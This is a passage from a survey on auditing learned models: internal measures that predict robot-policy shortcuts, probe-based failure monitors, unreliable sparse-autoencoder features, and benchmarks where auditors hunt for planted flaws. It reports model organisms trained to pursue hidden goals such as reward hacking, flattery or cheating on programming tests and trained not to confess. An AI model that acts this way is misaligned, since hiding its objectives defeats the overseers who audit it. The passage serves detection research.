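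The cutting experiment may not carry over directly to a grader built on a vision-language model. π0.5 can use the instruction when it processes images. Many vision-language models process each part of the input using only what came before it, so they can't use the instruction to process images placed ahead of it. An engineer would have to find out where such a grader combines the images with the instruction before deciding what to block.

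### Internal measures that track behaviour

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that an internal measure can predict a shortcut. They trained policies on two tasks and always filmed each task from its own camera angle. At test time, they paired each task's instruction with the other task's camera angle. Some policies performed the task named in the instruction, while others performed the one associated with the camera angle.

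Their action margin predicts which will happen without running the robot. Let h be the average activation in the last layer of the action network for a crossed pair. Let c_task be the average for the training pair with the same instruction, and c_cue the average for the training pair with the same camera angle. The margin is

m = ( ‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖ ) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

If c_task is at (0, 0), c_cue is at (4, 0) and h is at (3, 1), then h is 3.16 from c_task and 1.41 from c_cue, so the margin m is 0.44. A positive margin means the activation lies closer to the task the camera suggests. Across 21 combinations of seven models and three sizes of camera difference, the margin had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.83 with the share of attempts that followed the camera.

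The margin does better than an ordinary probe, which tests only whether the activations contain the instruction. It puts the instruction and the cue in conflict and measures which one moves the activations. But a developer has to know the cue in advance, and here the researchers had planted it.

The margin would save less work for a reward model than for a robot, where it replaces a slow physical run. A developer can immediately get the reward model's output on a crossed recording, which is a single score, so in most cases it would be simpler to look at the score.

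The same study shows how a probe can fail to detect a repair. The researchers developed a training method that makes the visual signal for task identity unstable, so that the policy comes to rely on the words. In π0, the share of crossed attempts that followed the camera fell from 99% to 0%, and success rose from 0% to 48%. Yet linear probes trained afterwards could still identify the task from the visual activations, even though that information no longer determined the action.

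Another internal measure failed when training changed it directly. *Language share* compares how far the instruction and the camera angle each move the action activations from one task towards the other. When Gerigk and colleagues trained models with a penalty on attention to the images, language share rose above 90% in every model they evaluated. But π0 still followed the camera in 68% of crossed attempts and π0.5 in 79%, so their high language share did not mean they had been repaired.

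A probe that monitors a robot while it works only needs to detect from the activations that something is going wrong, whether or not the policy uses that information. *Progress Probes P²* estimates how much of a task remains from π0.5's activations, and raises an alarm if the robot falls too far behind a typical successful attempt. The table gives the AUROC for detecting failures in six simulated tasks, over whole attempts and at individual moments.

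| Monitor | Whole attempts | Moments | Moments, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.794 |
| SAFE-MLP (activations, trained on failures too) | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.866 |
| FAIL-Detect (image features only) | 0.881 | 0.857 | 0.656 |
| Robometer | 0.779 | 0.666 | – |
| Robometer, fine-tuned on these tasks | 0.922 | 0.830 | – |

The probe was trained only on successes and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Robometer. The monitor that used only image features was better at identifying when failures occurred on familiar tasks, but its advantage disappeared on unseen tasks. In another comparison, the same type of probe reached 0.93 on π0.5's activations and 0.88 on those of PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5 was built from. Most of the signal was therefore available without any training on robot actions.

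On a real robot, the paper reports an AUROC, averaged over moments, of 0.78 for the probe and 0.75 for the fine-tuned Robometer. Simply averaging its figures for the six tasks gives 0.72 and 0.70, and another monitor that uses activations averages 0.76, so the ranking is uncertain. When the robot poured coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26, much worse than chance. The researchers suggest that a small spill may barely change the activations. A robot that smoothly picks up the wrong cup might also appear to be on schedule, but the study doesn't report such failures separately.

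### Features that miss cases or have the wrong name

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives an auditor a list of features to inspect, but people usually name a feature from the inputs that activate it most strongly. Those examples can't show which inputs the feature misses. A feature whose top examples all involve pans might not activate on copper pans, and it would then add nothing to the score in a case where the auditor was relying on it.

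Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features in a language model fail to respond to texts similar to ones that activate them. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the feature. Most of the 1,347 features that an automated test had rated highly interpretable responded to more than half of the new texts, but 82 did not, and 23 of those responded to at most a fifth. People compared 62 of the texts that failed to activate a feature with the originals and rated 79% of them indistinguishable, almost the same as the 83% for texts that had activated the feature.

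Only about 6% of the interpretable features were this unreliable, but the researchers excluded features that occurred too rarely or failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries, which had a million entries. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, so an auditor who uses a larger dictionary to find rarer faults may get less reliable features.

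A feature can also respond consistently to something other than what its name suggests. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features of good mathematical reasoning. They trained an SAE on 1,000 high-reward answers and 1,000 low-reward ones. A selected group of features separated the two sets with a silhouette score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005.

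The selected features were probably detecting whether an answer was complete, which Nagilla and colleagues conclude accounts for most of the separation. A classifier that only counted words and phrases separated held-out answers with an AUROC of 0.75. Length, a properly closed reasoning section and a boxed final answer together gave 0.70 in cross-validation. The box appeared in 99% of the good answers and 69% of the bad ones. An SAE trained on ordinary text didn't separate the sets at all, so the clean result also depended on fitting and selecting features on the same data. The researchers ran the training only once and briefly, so the exact figures may not be typical.

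A robot audit could go wrong in the same way. If successful recordings usually end with the arm at rest, a feature that separates successes from failures may detect a resting arm. An auditor who named it "task completed" would miss the shortcut the audit was meant to find. Before accepting the name, the auditor should check how well recording length, the arm's final position and the gripper's state separate successes from failures in the same recordings.

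An SAE can also reconstruct activations accurately and still lose information the system uses. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's activations with an SAE's reconstruction that captured over 95% of their variance, and the policy's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. That SAE averaged over the 50 steps of a planned movement, and the policy kept working with an SAE that treated each step separately. The few percent of variance that the first SAE lost contained most of what the robot needed, and an equally small loss could remove a feature that decides a reward.

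### Testing the auditors

Researchers can test an audit by planting a flaw in a model and asking people or agents who haven't been told what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Three of four blinded teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*. Tests with human teams are hard to repeat because the participants know the answer afterwards.

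AuditBench uses an AI agent instead of teams, and 56 models instead of one. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours with either example conversations or documents describing them, then trained the models not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success.

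| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the model's outputs. The five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. Trying many varied prompts worked best, which counts against the claim that auditors need access to a network's internals.

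Some of the disappointing results came from the agent rather than the tools. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE produced features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. SAEs did help with a model that opposed AI regulation, raising success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Using many generated prompts and writing the start of the model's answer for it revealed the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might make better use of internal evidence, which could change the ranking of the tools.

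The way researchers plant a flaw also affects the result. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 models with planted quirks. One internal tool, which decodes a middle layer as if it were the last, was better at recovering the quirk from models that had kept their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). A crude planting method can therefore make a useful tool look poor by damaging the model. It can also make a tool look too good by leaving an obvious trace in the activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that tools which help with planted behaviours may not help as much with behaviours that arise naturally.

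Wang and colleagues planted biases in their own models' medical reasoning, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. They tested each bias on pairs of question sets that differed only in whether the triggering detail appeared. A well-planted bias changes the answer often when the detail is present and rarely when it's absent.

An audit test also needs models without a planted flaw. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a blind auditor read transcripts from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Under one prompt, which forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no hidden quirk only 8% of the time. Under two other prompts, it was correct about 50% of the time. The auditor usually reported a vague goal, such as keeping users engaged, that could apply to almost any model.

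### A planted flaw in a joint space

The same method could test audits of a translator. For the kitchen robot, researchers could train several translators on the same sentences with different recordings. The recordings for the flawed translators would usually show the gripper closed when the arm stayed far from the pan, while those for the clean translators would show it open and closed equally often at every distance. Because the flaw would arise through ordinary training, it would avoid some of the traces that later fine-tuning leaves. Hwang and colleagues' cubes already provide such a flaw, in which colour stood in for size.

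Before the audit, the researchers would confirm the flaw with pairs of recordings that differ only in the gripper. They would also match the flawed and clean translators for accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons, so that auditors couldn't spot the flawed ones by a low score. Other translators should have different flaws, including rare ones and some involving properties not on any standard list of tests.

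One group of auditors would receive only the scores and could request any recordings. Another would also receive the encoders, activations and SAE features, and both would have the same total time and computing budget. The difference in their success would measure what access to the internals adds. AuditBench suggests that the first group could be hard to outperform.

Auditors must be limited to a few guesses, because a robot scene offers fewer plausible cues than a conversation. If there were 20 candidate cues and an auditor could name ten, random guessing would succeed half the time, compared with 5% of the time for a single guess. Auditors should also have to predict a specific mistake, which a fresh recording can then check. For example, they might predict that an open-gripper pass far from the pan will score below a closed-gripper pass near it.

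False alarms matter as much as missed flaws. Suppose auditors flag 80% of flawed translators but also 60% of clean ones, and one translator in ten is flawed in practice. Out of 100 translators, they would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag 54, so about one warning in eight would be right. If they flagged just 5% of the clean ones, nearly two in three warnings would be right.
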